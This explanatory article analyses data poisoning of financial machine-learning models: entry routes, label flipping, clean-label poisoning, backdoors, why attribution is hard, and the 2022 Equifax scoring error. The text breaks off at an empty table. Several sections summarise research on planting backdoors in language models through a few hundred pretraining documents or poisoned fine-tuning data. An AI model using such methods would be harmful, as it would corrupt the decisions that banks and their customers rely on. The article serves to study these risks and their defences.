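# Poisoned AI models in finance: why manipulation is hard to attribute and can look normal to regulators

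## What is poisoning of a financial model, and what does attributing it mean?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The model's rules come from past examples rather than being written by hand. Banks, insurers and trading firms use such models to score loan applicants, stop suspicious card payments, flag possible money laundering and place orders on exchanges. Outsiders supply many of the examples, and some of them would gain if the models produced different results.

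According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the first known poisoning attack took place in 2006 and targeted a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Discussion of poisoning in finance is more recent. Hershkovitz (2026) writes in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), that poisoning in finance looks like a change in the economy and becomes difficult to attribute, while regulatory signals look normal. Whether this is right depends on how data reaches a financial model and on what "attribution" covers.

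### How a financial model learns

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), from three US banking agencies, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. A credit-scoring model is one example. To build it, a lender gathers records of old loans. Each record has features, such as the borrower's income and existing debts, and a label, either repaid or defaulted. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The model then scores new applicants, and the lender approves those above a cut-off. Months or years later, when those loans have been repaid or defaulted, the lender can fit the model again on the newer data, which is called retraining.

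Trading and money-laundering models go through the same cycle at different speeds. A trading model can get its labels within seconds, since the label is often just the next price change. A money-laundering model may have to rely on an analyst's opinion of an alert, because the bank seldom learns for certain what the customer was doing.

For card fraud there is a detailed account of the daily routine. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, worked with the payments company Worldline on a stream of 12 million transactions, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Each day the system scores the incoming transactions and raises 100 alerts. Investigators contact the cardholders concerned and record each transaction as fraud or genuine, and those answers join the training data for the next day. For the task of finding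 stolen cards, the score is a weighted average of two models:

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid x) = w\,P_{\text{delayed}}(\text{fraud}\mid x) + (1-w)\,P_{\text{feedback}}(\text{fraud}\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the transaction and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The "delayed" model learns from old transactions whose status the firm can treat as known, and the "feedback" model learns from the investigators' recent answers. The feedback model is meant to keep up with changing behaviour, but it also allows a fairly small number of recent answers to move the score, and this effect is stronger when *w* is lower.

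In one variant that Carcillo and colleagues describe, the system can label some unchecked transactions as genuine, because fraud is so rare that the label will almost always be right. But a fraudster who stays below the alert threshold can then get fraudulent payments into the training data labelled as genuine, without changing any labels.

### Who can write to the data

Customers add to a model's training data when they fill in application forms, make payments, repay or default on loans, and dispute charges. This is the hardest poisoning route to close, because customers don't need to break into anything and a lender can't build its model without learning from them.

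In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021) draw on their work at Booking.com to describe how an online platform gets its fraud labels. Most come from the case findings of staff who investigate fraud, and others come from outside, for example when a card issuer reports a fraud. When the system blocks a payment automatically, however, no card issuer will ever report whether it was fraudulent, so the platform never receives the label that would show whether the block was right. A poisoned model could therefore wrongly block a class of customers for some time without producing evidence of the error.

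Vendors are a third route. US banks buy data, parameter values and whole models from outside firms. According to the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank may not receive the underlying code, data or methodology, since these can be proprietary. One bad feed can reach many subscribers, and FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists market data, credit references and the watchlists that banks use to screen customers as feeds that, if compromised, could carry poisoned data into a bank without its knowledge.

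Banks that train a model together can also expose one another to poisoning. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model while each keeps its customer data at home. Swift (2025), the interbank messaging cooperative, tested this with 13 global banks, using ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as one trained on a single institution's data. But the privacy that makes federated learning attractive also makes it vulnerable. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When AI Meets Wall Street* that each participant sends only a mathematical summary of what its data taught the model, and the central server may not look at the underlying records. A dishonest participant can falsify its records, which is data poisoning, or falsify the summary directly, which is called model poisoning.

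The last entry point is the open web. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways of building a model that give an attacker an opening: training from scratch on data from outside repositories, adapting a model downloaded from someone else, and handing the whole training job to a contractor. A trading firm that adapts a downloaded language model to read financial news is using the second, so its model has already been trained on whatever text the original developers scraped. NIST warns that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training.

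All of these routes stay open after a model enters service. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, banks should consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping a model when its performance drifts from expectations, and poisoned records can enter each time the model is refit on newer data.

### The main kinds of poisoning

In its simplest form, data poisoning in finance means steadily feeding a model misleading records. FINOS gives the example of fraudsters who systematically feed false information to a credit-scoring model that keeps learning from new data. Researchers classify attacks partly by technique and partly by aim.

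*Label flipping* changes recorded outcomes and leaves the rest of each row unchanged. In Zeng and colleagues' credit example, the attacker inverts the default labels on selected past borrowers, so that loans that went bad appear as repaid. The retrained model then approves similar high-risk applicants. The attacker needs to be able to alter recorded outcomes, which suggests a member of staff, a contractor or an intruder in the records system.

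*Clean-label poisoning* needs no such access. NIST defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls the training examples but not their labels. Suppose a ring of borrowers takes out many small loans with the same unusual combination of occupation, district and loan purpose, and repays every one. The label "repaid" is true each time, so a reviewer who checked every row against the bank's accounts would find no errors. After retraining, the model treats that combination as safe, and the ring applies for large loans it does not intend to repay.

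A *backdoor* is a hidden rule that changes a model's output only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) illustrates this with a model that decides whether a transaction should go to fraud review. The clean answer is yes, with a score of 0.87, but the backdoor lets a transaction that carries the trigger bypass the check. The attacker in this scenario controls both the training data and the training process behind the released model. The fraud case is only an illustration, because the paper's experiments used other tasks, such as routing support requests and handling subscription cancellations. When the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string, an ordinary user can set it off by accident, so innocent customers of a bank could also benefit from the backdoor.

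The attacker's aim matters as much as the technique. Cinà and colleagues distinguish indiscriminate attacks, which try to make the model wrong as often as possible, from targeted attacks, which change its answers on a few chosen cases. A saboteur might want an indiscriminate attack, but a thief wants a targeted one, because a lender is likely to notice a model that fails on everyone and may withdraw it before the thief is paid.

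### Where poisoning stops

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the model's inputs but not the model itself. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that guarded US unemployment benefits, using masks, deepfakes and other people's photographs. None of these attempts required changing what the system had learned. Investigators of an evasion attack can concentrate on the inputs around the bad decision, while investigators of a poisoning attack have to go back through all the data the model learned from. For a backdoor, they have to examine both the inputs and the training data, because the attacker must plant the rule during training and later present the trigger.

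The literature does not always follow this distinction. Zeng and colleagues classify a 2016 attack on a price-forecasting model as poisoning, although they describe the model as fixed and known in advance. The attacker slightly changed the recent values the model used to make forecasts. This is closer to evasion under NIST's division between training-stage and deployment-stage attacks. Anyone who counts "poisoning attacks on finance" from survey tables should check what the attacker changed in each case.

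Honest errors are harder to separate from poisoning because the data can be identical. Suppose one cardholder forgets a purchase and reports it as fraud. Another remembers the purchase but lies to get the money back. A third files false disputes against a competitor's shop so that the fraud model will start declining the shop's customers. All three add a genuine payment labelled "fraud" to the training data, but only the third is poisoning in the sense used here, because only the third person wanted to change the model.

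Ordinary market manipulation targets the current price. A trader who places large orders intending to cancel them wants other traders to misread demand for a few seconds or minutes. If a trading model later trains on that day's data, it learns from a false picture of demand, but this is a side effect. If the trader places those orders to shape what rivals' models learn, the same conduct is both manipulation and poisoning. The order book alone will not show whether the trader had that purpose.

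### Five questions in one word

"Attribution" usually suggests naming a culprit. For a poisoned model it covers five separate questions:

1. Was there manipulation at all?
2. Which data carried it?
3. Where did that data enter?
4. Who was responsible?
5. What did they intend?

Suppose a lender finds 400 defaulted loans labeled "repaid" in its training set, all from the same broker. The pattern looks suspicious, but a faulty import of that broker's files would also produce it. If the lender rules out that fault, it has answered the first question, whether someone tampered with the data, but not the second, which rows caused the bad approvals. These 400 may not be the cause, and others may have escaped notice. The rows also don't show where the labels were changed. The loan outcomes may have passed from a collections team to an outside servicer and then to a data warehouse, and the error could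 have entered at any step. Only provenance, a record of where data came from and what was done to it on the way, can narrow this down, provided somebody kept it.

Suppose the records point to one login at the servicer. That identifies an account, which its owner may have used, lent or had stolen. Even a confession leaves open the fifth question, whether the person meant to affect the model. An employee who marked bad loans as repaid to protect a bonus may never have heard of the model. That employee falsified records but did not poison the model, even though the damage to it could be just as bad. The answer about intent can therefore change the answer to the first question, whether the model was poisoned.

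These questions can also be answered out of order. A whistleblower might establish who poisoned the model and why without identifying the bad rows, which would leave the lender unable to repair it. Attribution is rarely a problem in laboratory work, because the researchers are the attackers and choose the goal, the access and the poisoned records before the experiment starts. An investigator at a bank has to work these out starting from a bad loan.

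### The INSS claim and its sources

In a short paragraph in section 4.4 of the memorandum, Hershkovitz argues that financial poisoning is exceptionally dangerous because "it resembles a shift in economic conditions" rather than a hack. Hershkovitz adds that attribution then "becomes difficult" and that regulatory signals appear normal while they mask the adversary's influence. Hershkovitz does not specify there which of the five questions becomes difficult, or name any regulator or particular signal.

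The passage has no footnote. The paragraph before it, on how poisoned models might redirect capital or distort prices, has a note citing three general reviews of poisoning, one study of attacks on regression models (models that predict a number) and a web page by Lumenova, which sells AI governance products. The surrounding text gives four types of harm as examples: biased credit scores, fraud models that pass illicit payments, distorted risk estimates and trading algorithms manipulated so that an adversary profits. It doesn't name an institution, date or loss for any of them.

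Hershkovitz uses the same reasoning elsewhere in the memorandum, writing that poisoned military logistics models would appear to suffer from "natural drift" and that errors in a poisoned power-grid forecast would resemble ordinary model drift. The financial version therefore looks like a general argument about poisoning applied to another sector. It may still be correct, since economies do shift and a rise in a lender's default rate has many possible innocent explanations. But banks also keep accounts, contracts and payment records, which have no equivalent in power-grid sensor data. In the paragraph on finance, Hershkovitz does not consider whether these records would help an investigator.

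The memorandum offers four case studies as real-world evidence: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to post offensive messages in 2016; the manipulation of Wikipedia and the LAION image collection; the Russian-linked Pravda network of websites; and a 2018 study in which researchers poisoned a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. None involves a bank, insurer or trading firm.

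## How much damage can a little poisoned data do?

Researchers have poisoned models that judge insurance claims, bank transfers, customers' payment histories and trades, but only in the laboratory. In one experiment a fraud-detection model lost more than a fifth of its accuracy, which an insurer would notice. In others the model did about as well as before on ordinary cases and failed only on those the attacker had picked. The difference depends partly on how many records were corrupted, but also on which cases those records resemble and what the researchers let the attacker change.

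### Why a few records can be enough

A training algorithm looks for the settings that make a model's average error as small as possible. If a lender has *n* honest records and an attacker adds *m* more, the algorithm minimises

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n+m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell(\theta;x'_j,y'_j)\right)$$

θ stands for the model's internal numbers, ℓ for the size of the error on one record, *x* for the record's features and *y* for its label. The primes mark the attacker's records. Every record counts equally, so a hundred false ones among a million barely change the total error. But many models can fit different parts of the data separately, and where there are few genuine records, the attacker's may outnumber them.

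Suppose the lender in the earlier example of clean-label poisoning has 100,000 old loans, of which 5% defaulted. Only 40 of them went to people with the same unusual combination of traits as the ring of borrowers, and 12 of those 40 (30%) defaulted. The ring then takes out 80 small loans and repays them all. The default rate for that combination drops to 12 in 120, or 10%, while the rate for the whole loan book moves from 5% to 4.996%.

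The same arithmetic makes the harm hard to see in the overall figures. When accuracy falls by *d* percentage points in a group that makes up a share *s* of all cases, overall accuracy falls by *s* × *d*. The 120 loans are about 0.12% of the book, so getting every one wrong would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.12 points. Fraud models have this problem even without an attacker. Fraud is so rare in the Worldline card data that a model missing every case would still be 99.8% accurate.

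In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tried to worsen a model's performance on one group of cases without affecting the rest. Adding 126 pictures to the training data made an image classifier wrong on 74% of one group, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. In a dataset of faces, adding 29 pictures raised the error in one group by 50%. The attacker could add records but could not change existing ones, see the training data or read the model's parameters. However, the attacker had similar data from another source and enough computing power to train a comparable model.

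A bank's customers have part of this access because they can add records. But the attacker in these experiments also chose the labels on the added records, which customers can't do directly. For each record they poison, they have to repay a loan to get a "repaid" label, or default and accept the consequences to get a "defaulted" one.

Some groups are also much easier to attack than others. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, looked for the smallest set of poisoned records that would make a simple linear model misclassify at least half of a given group. On a standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, the size of that set varied widely between groups. A group was easy to attack when a model could misclassify it without much increase in average error on clean data. A lender could calculate this for a group it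 already suspects is vulnerable. Listing vulnerable groups in advance would be harder, because Rose and colleagues had little success finding recognisable traits that predicted vulnerability in general.

### Damage that monitoring would notice

*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested label flipping on an insurance-fraud model, using a million insurance claims. The model was a random forest, in which many decision trees vote. Recall, the share of real frauds the model catches, was 88% when it was trained on clean data and 47% when 5% of the labels were flipped at random. Zeng and colleagues report this result in their survey of AI in finance.

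Along with recall, accuracy fell, from 97.2% to 74.5%. Precision, the share of fraud alerts that were right, fell from 79% to 38%, and the share of honest claims that the model flagged rose from 0.5% to 2.8%. An insurer that compared predictions with outcomes would be very unlikely to miss a 23-point drop in accuracy, although Kure and colleagues call the poisoned model's accuracy "deceptive".

These numbers can't all describe the same test set. A model that caught 47% of frauds and wrongly flagged 2.8% of honest claims would have an accuracy of 74.5% only if about 45% of the claims were fraudulent. With that much fraud, about 93% of its alerts would be right, but the reported figure is 38%. If the 38% is correct, about 3.5% of the claims were fraudulent and accuracy would be near 95%, so the damage would be much harder to notice than it seems. In the workflow as described, the data was also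 poisoned before it was split into training and test sets, so some of the "errors" may come from corrupted test labels. The experiment is reasonable evidence that randomly flipping labels can harm a fraud model, but I would not rely on the size of the effect.

The attacker in this experiment could rewrite recorded outcomes throughout the claims file. If the 5% covers all labels, that means 50,000 changed records. Only a database administrator, a contractor or an intruder with the same rights could do this, not a policyholder. Such a person would have little reason to flip labels at random, because changing a few chosen ones would pay better.

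Zeng and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Gallagher and others on models that forecast stock prices and futures returns. The researchers swapped the buy and sell labels on 10% of the training samples, chosen by profitability, and trading losses rose by more than 130%. A trading firm watches its profits closely, so it would notice this damage too, although it might blame the market. An outsider would struggle to carry out this attack because trading firms can calculate such labels from price records themselves. The attacker would have to get into the firm's research data or move market prices.

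### When the attacker cannot choose the labels

A thief who has taken over some customers' online banking has much less power than a database administrator. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates such a thief using two sets of real transfers from an Italian bank, one of about 584,000 and one of about 471,000, with artificial frauds added. The thief watches how thirty customers spend and sends transfers in their names, choosing the amount and the time but not whether the transfer is labelled as fraud. Any transfer that gets past the bank's fraud model enters the training data as legitimate at the next weekly or fortnightly retraining, and the thief then tries larger sums.

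Over two months, a thief with little or no knowledge of the model stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the type of model and how greedy the thief was. The models eventually caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims. The transfers that got through made up about 0.01% to 0.02% of all transfers. The thief stole at most about €105,000 when the bank used random forests, but more than three times as much with some simpler models. Knowing which features the model used and when the bank retrained it made no consistent difference. A thief with complete knowledge of the system was never caught and took up to about €1 million, but Paladini and colleagues call that degree of knowledge "hardly achievable in reality".

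Because the damage is limited to thirty targeted customers out of more than 58,000, it has almost no effect on a bank-wide accuracy figure. Paladini and colleagues point out that a slow attacker might have to continue for a long time before performance fell noticeably.

Much of the access that this experiment gives the thief is realistic, since criminals do infect customers' devices and many fraud models retrain on recent payments. It is less realistic to assume that the thief has a set of real bank transfers to practise on, which the researchers admit is difficult because banks don't publish them. The experiment also assumes that only the fraud model can protect a victim. At the upper end of the range, the thief took almost €13,000 per victim, and many people would notice that within two months and complain. The bank could then relabel the transfers as fraud, which would end the theft and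 repair the training data.

Each successful transfer fooled the current model and also corrupted the data for the next one, so the stolen sums do not measure the effect of poisoning alone, either. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results, which makes it hard to say how much of the money was stolen because of the altered models.

A slow poisoning attack may cause few errors through many rounds of retraining and then cause a lot. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Zhan and others in which the attacker added a few malicious records before each retraining. The model misclassified 0.21% of cases after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after fifteen. Bank customers have the access this attack requires, since they only need to keep submitting new records. But the data were artificial and had just two features, so a bank can infer little about its own models from the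 number of rounds. A lender that retrained every quarter would take almost four years to reach the fifteenth round, and would probably have rebuilt the model by then.

### Backdoors in payment histories

Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024), in *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, poisoned models that read a client's whole payment history. Each history was a list of merchant category codes, which record the kind of business the client paid. The models predicted whether a client would leave the bank, which of two age groups they belonged to, and whether they were married. None of these is a credit or fraud decision, though lenders could use similar models for both.

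The researchers added one or two rare codes to the end of 10% of the training histories and reversed those histories' labels. In most tests, one to three codes were enough to set off the backdoor. To see how well it was hidden, they counted how often the poisoned model and a clean one gave the same answer on untouched histories. The table shows the results for one type of neural network, the Transformer, with a two-code trigger. The last column is for a version with extra parts designed to hide the backdoor.

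| Prediction | Client histories | Accuracy of clean model | Agreement with clean model, ordinary backdoor | Agreement with clean model, hidden backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client leaves the bank | 3,890 | 64.1% | 62.3% | 81.0% |
| Age group | 29,862 | 63.7% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Marital status | 721,580 | 62.9% | 87.4% | 88.8% |

On the smallest dataset, the ordinary backdoor changed more than a third of the answers for clients unrelated to the attack. A bank that compared the old and new models client by client would see these changes even if overall accuracy had not moved, but it might not find them suspicious. The clean models were weak, with accuracies between 55% and 64% on tasks where guessing gives about 50%, and two unpoisoned versions of a weak model can also often give different answers.

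Ermilova and colleagues made the best-hidden backdoor with a different method, taking a finished clean model and changing only the numbers that represent the rare codes. The altered model was exactly as accurate as the clean one on untouched histories, but the backdoor worked reliably only for marital status.

This method, like the version with extra parts, requires control over training. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call any such attack "model poisoning", which is broader than the federated-learning sense of the term. A bank gives that control to a vendor who delivers a finished model, but never to a customer. A customer could not plant even the ordinary backdoor, which for marital status required reversing the labels on tens of thousands of histories. Using the backdoor is far easier, since a customer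 could produce the trigger with a few purchases.

### Language models

Later experiments on language models used a far smaller share of poisoned data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They chose a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

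A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models the hardest to poison. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant, an attacker targeting a larger model has more places to plant them without having to plant more.

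An attacker can do this without access to a bank, by getting text into the data that a model developer collects from the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated that about 0.13% of attempts to do so through web page comments would succeed. Getting 250 documents into the training data would therefore take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated commenting.

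However, gibberish is simple to teach, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a harmful behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. With the more effective of two triggers, it produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 tries for 92.7% of prompts. Without a trigger it almost never did, and its scores on standard tests stayed close to those of a clean model.

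But 0.1% of that text was about 500,000 documents. With the weaker trigger, the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4% when Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500. The figure of 250 therefore applies to a simple backdoor in a model that has had no further training, and an attacker who wants a model to take a particular action may need many more. Neither team tested a financial task. A bank that adapts a downloaded model could inherit such a backdoor, but the attacker would not know in advance which bank would use the model or for what.

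Fine-tuning, in which a firm trains an existing model further on its own examples, gives an attacker a more direct route to a particular bank. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned two existing models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, even when the researchers increased the Llama model's clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The experiment assumes that the attacker can write both the request and the model's answer. Firms often buy such examples from outside contractors, and a bank that does so gives those contractors this access.

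## Has a financial model been poisoned in practice?

At least one published paper claims that a financial model has been poisoned in practice. *Artificial intelligence and cybersecurity in banking sector* (Kovačević, Radenković and Nikolić, 2024) states that attackers manipulated the training data of a financial institution's fraud-detection system, which then let fraudulent payments through. The paper doesn't name the institution, give the date or the amount stolen, or cite a source for the claim.

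The sentence appears twice in the paper by Kovačević and colleagues. The first time, it ends a list of attack types that they credit to Koball, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Security*. The abstract of that article covers a threat model and a new way to classify attacks, but doesn't mention an incident at a bank. The second time, it comes straight after a scenario that Kovačević and colleagues call hypothetical, about a model that detects security breaches. An illustration may have been repeated as a real event. Wang's slides for a February 2026 seminar on the same subject, *Securing Machine Learning* (2026), contain no bank case either, though they list "undetectable and untraceable attacks" among the field's challenges.

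The record of the face-check attacks on ID.me names the company and gives a period and a count of attempts, but those were evasion attacks. Neither Kovačević and colleagues nor Hershkovitz offers anything comparable for poisoning in finance, although Hershkovitz calls data poisoning in general "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability". The claim about the unnamed institution could still be true, since a bank has good reasons to keep such an episode quiet, but it is an anecdote without a record that others can check.

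### The Equifax error of 2022

An accident at Equifax, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, is much better documented. It shows how wrong data spreads among lenders, but not whether anyone has corrupted such data on purpose.

On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that Equifax had put "test code" into live service, and its *Consent Order* (2025) says the server then worked out some facts about borrowers from a fixed date instead of the current one. These included the age of a person's oldest account and the number of credit enquiries in the past month, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022). The scoring formulas were sound, but the wrong inputs produced wrong scores. The error changed what went into finished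 models and not what they had learned, so it was not poisoning even in its effects.

Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, five days after the change, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement document. It refers to "unexpected score values" but leaves open whether Equifax's own checks or a customer raised the alarm. In August 2022 the House Financial Services Committee (2022) was still asking Equifax when it had discovered the problem. Equifax fixed the error partly on 6 April and fully on 8 April. The company was already investigating for more than two of the three weeks in which wrong scores went out.

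The number of people affected depends on what is counted. Equifax's analysis, which the CFPB cites, found that more than 600,000 people received scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. Equifax (2022) said publicly that fewer than 300,000 people's scores shifted by at least 25 points, but it did not separate rises from falls. Lawyers for the affected consumers say in Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) that about 4 million people had their scores lowered. However, the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) covers anyone whose reported score or underlying attributes differed from the correct values, in either direction.

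Most of the changes were small. An industry source told National Mortgage Professional that about 88% of the mortgage scores from the affected server had not changed. Fewer than 9% had moved by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Even if every change had gone in the same direction and those of more than 20 points had averaged 50, the average score would have moved by no more than 2 points, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850.

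### Who heard about it, and when

Lenders learned of the error weeks after Equifax had fixed it. The reseller SharperLending told its customers about it on 19 May in *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), adding that the error had affected requests through every connection, including the one to Equifax's newer cloud system. A week later, National Mortgage Professional reported that Equifax was not notifying consumers. In early June, Fannie Mae (2022) and Freddie Mac (2022), the two government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, announced that they had only recently learned of the problem.

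Equifax's chief executive told an investor conference in June that the company had been working with customers for five or six weeks, which suggests that some of them learned of the problem in late April or May. The company made a public statement on 2 August, almost four months after the repair. By then, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported the story (Fortune, 2022).

Borrowers could hardly have found the error themselves, because the information in their credit reports was correct throughout. A reviewer looking for clean-label poisoning faces the same difficulty.

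Some decisions based on the wrong scores also stood after the scores were corrected. In a letter to lenders on 24 June, *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022), Fannie Mae told them that they did not have to reconsider loans they had approved using a wrong score, but that it would use the corrected scores to price those loans. This helped people who had received a mortgage, but not applicants whom lenders had turned away, since they had no loan to reprice. A lender that later retrained its own model on applications from those weeks without replacing the scores would also have used bad data.

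Equifax could at least work out what the scores should have been by rerunning the calculations with corrected code and comparing the results with the scores it had sent out. It could do this because the credit reports were intact and it knew which change had caused the error. A lender with a poisoned model may have neither intact data nor a known cause.

A less conspicuous error at Equifax lasted much longer. In March 2022 another coding mistake duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 credit files. The CFPB found that Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but was still removing duplicates in November. During the clean-up it found 10,000 more, which its systems had been generating since at least January 2020. Scattered errors in individual files had gone uncorrected for over two years, while an error that shifted scores across the country prompted an investigation within days. Two errors at one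 company can't establish a rule, but an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would try to imitate the scattered errors.

The legal cases have taken years. Pennsylvania settled with Equifax for $485,000 in March 2024, and New York's attorney general obtained $725,000, as National Mortgage News reported in *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. In January 2025 the CFPB imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covered failures in handling consumers' disputes and identity theft. A class action led to the $100 million settlement, which a federal judge preliminarily approved on 17 August 2026. The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027. Equifax did not admit wrongdoing in the Pennsylvania, CFPB or class settlements.

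US law requires credit bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures" to keep their reports accurate, so the authorities could act without finding a culprit or showing that anyone meant harm. If an outsider had corrupted the scores, the same law might have let the authorities act against Equifax without identifying the attacker.

### Why a thief might prefer something else

Sceptics can attribute a lack of known poisoning cases to criminals having easier ways to steal from a bank, rather than to concealment. An employee who can change recorded loan outcomes may also be able to approve a loan for a friend or copy customer records and sell them. An intruder with the same access can demand a ransom. Market manipulators have not needed to poison models either. The banks that rigged Libor, a benchmark interest rate, submitted false figures, and the trader whom US authorities linked to the 2010 Flash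 Crash placed fake orders.

Poisoning is also a slow and uncertain way to make money. The corrupted records have to survive the bank's data cleaning, the retrained model has to behave as the attacker hoped, and the bank has to put it into service. If each step has a 60% chance of success, the whole plan works about 22% of the time. To match the average return of a theft that was sure to succeed, a successful poisoning would have to bring in more than four times as much, even before counting the months of waiting.

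*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which Yanyun Wang summarises in a *Reading Note*, compared the six most studied attacks with the way AI is used in practice. It found that researchers often overestimate what attackers can do. For poisoning and backdoors, they tend to assume that the attacker controls a large part of the training data, which real attackers seldom do. An outsider can add to a bank's loan records, for example, only by borrowing.

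These arguments are persuasive about thieves who can choose their methods, but less so about fraudsters who poison the model as a by-product. The thief simulated by Paladini and colleagues poisoned the model simply by stealing. Partial knowledge of the system did not consistently help the thief, so knowing little about the pipeline is not always much of an obstacle.

Cost also matters less to an attacker who isn't after money. Hershkovitz includes states and corporate competitors among the possible attackers, and argues that they may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it. This is plausible for a language model that learns from the web, but much less so for a credit model that learns from a lender's own accounts.

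Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice, so the surveys that sceptics also cite, in which practitioners report few attacks on their models, may undercount them. Public records have the same limitation.

### How much a lack of known cases proves

Suppose that several attacks have taken place and none has become public. How surprising this would be depends on the chance, *p*, that someone both finds an attack and discloses it. If there have been *n* attacks, and the discovery of one does not affect the others, then

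$$P(\text{no public trace}) = (1-p)^n$$

The table gives the results for ten and for fifty attacks.

| Chance that an attack becomes public | Ten attacks leave no trace | Fifty attacks leave no trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% | practically 0% |

The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against past attacks if attacks are likely to become public. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that there have been no attacks or exactly ten. If each attack has a 5% chance of becoming public, the lack of public cases should lower that person's estimate of the probability of ten attacks from 50% to 37%. If the chance is 50%, the estimate should fall to 0.1%.

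Nobody knows the real value of *p*, because measuring it would require counting the attacks that stayed hidden. One reason to think it is low is that an attack becomes public only if the firm notices that something is wrong, recognises it as manipulation and then tells someone outside. If each step had a 50% chance, *p* would be 12.5%, and there would be a 26% chance that none of ten attacks became public. Equifax noticed its problem within days but took months to disclose it publicly, even though it had no attacker to identify and had many customers who needed to know. A bank that found a fault in its own fraud model would have fewer outsiders to tell.

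Hershkovitz also gives a technical reason: tools that screen training data struggle to detect poisoned records that look valid, and audits of finished models can miss small distortions. If firms share these weaknesses, their chances of catching an attack are linked, and the simple formula makes the absence of known cases look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 5% at every firm or 50% at every firm. Ten attacks would then all go undetected 30% of the time, but putting the average *p* of 27.5% into the formula would give only 4%.

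*p* must also differ between kinds of attack. Randomly flipped labels that reduced the accuracy of an insurer's model by a fifth would be hard to miss, so the lack of known cases suggests that there have been few. It is much weaker evidence that attacks on, for example, thirty customers of a large bank are rare, because the bank could record the losses as ordinary fraud.

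## Why can poisoned data look like a change in the economy?

A lender's records describe its borrowers and whether they repaid, but not why a pattern in them changed. A recession can raise the recorded default rate, and so can an employee who edits the records. Whether the lender can tell the two apart depends on which parts of the data each one changes and what other information the lender has.

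### Three ways the data can change

Let *X* be a borrower's features and *Y* the outcome, repaid or defaulted. *P(X)* is the mix of borrowers, *P(Y)* is the overall default rate, and *P(Y* given *X)* is the chance that a borrower with particular features defaults. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on malware detection, defines a type of distribution shift for each of these distributions. In the table, a prime marks the distribution after the change.

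| Type | What changes | A real cause | Tampering with a similar effect |
|---|---|---|---|
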